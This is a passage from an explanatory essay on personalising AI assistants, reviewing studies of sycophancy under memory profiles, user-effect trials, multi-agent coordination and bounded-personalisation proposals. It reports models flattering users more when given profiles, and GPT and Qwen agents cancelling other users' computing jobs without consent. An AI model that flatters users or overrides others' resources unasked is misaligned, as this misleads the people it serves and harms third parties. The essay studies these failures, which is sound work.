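Personal information probably doesn't explain the whole effect. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated text of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For these models, a long prompt of any kind seems to encourage agreement. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction matters more than the details about the user. Giving each model another student's profile with the same instruction would help separate the effect of the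 instruction from that of the details.

Political answers followed a different pattern. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely two models' explanations of policy reflected their own views. Adding the students' conversations did not significantly change the average rating. But explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher when the model could describe a student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing about them. This looks like success when measured by satisfaction, but it could be a cost for a student who wanted to understand a policy, because they may have learned less about the case against it.

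OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. It later reported that it had seen some cases in which a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

### Do users themselves change?

Personalisation can change a model's answers without changing the people who read them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial from Google DeepMind, measured the effects on users directly. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships with others. One group's chatbot had no personal information, one had summaries of its earlier sessions with the participant, and one had a description drawn from a long survey the participant had filled in.

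Participants in the two personalised groups rated their chatbots as much more personalised. But they didn't feel closer to the chatbot than the first group did. Nor did they accept more impossible suggestions from it, report sharing more intimate information, or regret more of what they had shared. All three groups grew closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed.

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so familiarity can't explain the effect there, and the instruction to personalise may be the cause. Personal disclosures, counted in the messages themselves, increased faster over the five days in the memory group.

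Participants also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the survey group, who remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire feels more like a machine and is therefore a less tempting substitute for a friend. The result is a reason not to assume that all kinds of personalisation have the same effect.

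The trial is good evidence against large, quick effects on attachment and reliance. The researchers designed it to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones, and five paid sessions on assigned topics can't show what happens after a year of daily use. The researchers also didn't test whether the advice was good, and a chatbot could side with users too readily without making them feel any closer to it.

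### When one user's assistant affects other people

In the Reddit scenarios, the user was in conflict with someone else. If a model tells the user that they did nothing wrong, the other person may never get an apology, and no measure of the user's satisfaction would record that loss.

The earlier argument that a conditioned policy can serve each user without making anyone else worse off depends on each user's result being determined only by the answers that user gets. It can fail when one user's answers also affect other people. Suppose Ana's and Dev's assistants share a computing budget of 100 units. Each has one job that needs 60 units, and Ana's is worth 10 points while Dev's is worth 4. If both assistants start at once and use 50 units each, neither job finishes and the total is 0. One assistant serving both users could run Ana's job and get 10 points.

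*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this kind of situation with AI agents in 77 scenarios. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a team, in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding changes to a software release, patients sharing a fully booked clinic, and friends or travellers sharing a food order or a booking.

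The results for two Claude models in three of the settings were:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release: value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

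In the fourth setting, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did, and teams that couldn't exchange messages rarely honoured it. In the computing setting, teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

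The causes varied. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams were also bad at setting priorities. In the software setting, they added the more valuable change first in 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator.

Agents often failed to act on information that their team already had. When the facts arrived over several calls and Opus 5's teams failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. With group orders, the specific request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in about half of the runs that agent ordered before the message had reached its prompt.

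GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good result for the group can hide losses to the users whose jobs were cancelled or cut back.

The coordinator wasn't always clearly better. When patients gave all their information in one call, GPT-5.6-terra's teams did almost as well as its coordinator (89.6% against 89.9%). In the clinic, Opus 5's teams did better without messages than with them (81.0% against 69.5%). The agents there could still read shared notes about each patient, which may have been enough.

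Fairly simple changes also closed much of the gap. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the teams' success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the coordinators', although the coordinators seem not to have received the same instructions. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight, but not sixteen, beat the coordinator. For group orders, the researchers reran failed runs and stopped the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With this change, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

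In this study, each user had a separate agent rather than a personalised reward. No agent was trained on its user's feedback, and nothing in the study corresponds to the personalisation weight λ. The coordinator also saw every request, so part of its advantage was better information. Since leads and clearer instructions helped so much, most of the gap probably came from poor coordination rather than from agents favouring their own users too strongly.

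The problem of shared resources carries over to personalised assistants. If one user's result depends on what other users' assistants do, improving each assistant separately can lower average satisfaction. A developer who tests a personalised model with one user at a time would miss this effect.

### Where should personalisation stop?

Some costs of personalisation fall on people who never chose the personalised model, so a user's consent can't settle how far personalisation should go. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) start from the problem that a few developers and researchers set a shared model's norms for hundreds of millions of people who disagree. An earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds*, calls this a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because the preferences often come from paid annotators about whom developers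 publish little. Personalisation could return some of that power to users, but Vidgen told the Oxford Internet Institute that personalised models are a clear win "only up to a point". Somebody still has to decide what degree of personalisation is safe and acceptable to society.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, proposes bounded personalisation. Under this approach, behaviour that mainly affects the user can vary, but behaviour that affects other people or the truth of an answer must stay the same for everyone.

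| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Questions of values, sensitive or emotional subjects, vulnerable people |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, refusal of misinformation and of content that harms others |

The safeguards include telling users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct or delete it. Gârbacea also answers several objections, three of which concern harm.

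One danger of personalisation is that a model with a detailed picture of somebody's values and weaknesses could manipulate them. Gârbacea accepts this but replies that a shared model also influences people, by imposing the majority's norms on everybody. That only partly answers the objection, because a shared model may well make people more alike, but it can't choose the argument most likely to work on one particular person.

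It is uncertain how much more persuasive personalisation makes a language model. Akbulut and colleagues describe one study in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than unmatched ones. They also describe a study of political persuasion in which personalisation had only a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy.

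Critics also worry that personalised models will leave people hearing only what they already believe. A language model could do this more thoroughly than a news feed, because it also interprets and summarises what it finds. In reply, Gârbacea points to evidence that shared models narrow opinion too. In one study, heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

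The proposed solution is to satisfy the user's preferences as far as possible while requiring a minimum diversity of viewpoints. Many users might welcome this, since people can enjoy each answer and still dislike being shown only a narrow range of views. But a developer would have to decide which viewpoints count and how many are enough.

The third objection is that people can't hold a system to account if it behaves differently for every user. Gârbacea calls this a false choice, because a model can vary its style while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety. That is right in principle, but personalisation makes those commitments harder to test. An auditor who ran the Reddit scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no context would have seen sycophancy in 30% of answers, but would not have learned that a memory profile could more than double that rate. To check that the commitments hold,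 an auditor has to repeat the tests with many different profiles.

The boundary is also less clear than the table suggests. Gârbacea lists emphasis as something a system may adapt, but emphasis can change what a user does. Every sentence in an answer can be accurate while the answer leaves out half of the options that would have helped, or dwells on the user's grievances and barely mentions the other person's. In PRISK, accuracy hardly changed while the range of advice shrank by half, so a rule that protected only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

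The earlier two-response example showed that an additive reward can't enforce a firm limit. The common rules therefore need a separate filter or a constraint that no amount of user approval can outweigh.

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode combined more choice for users with limits that apply to everyone. The post announcing the withdrawal said that one default can't capture every preference and that users should be able to adjust the model's behaviour as far as is "safe and feasible". Users could already write custom instructions, and the company promised a choice of several default personalities and a way to steer the model with feedback during a conversation. The limits include the company's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

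Choice helps users who dislike the default, but it doesn't protect those who would choose to be flattered. OpenAI relies on testing to protect those users. Before the April update, its release process had no test for sycophancy. Afterwards, it said it was adding one and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when users in a trial liked the new version. The results from Jain and colleagues suggest that this test should be run with memory switched on.
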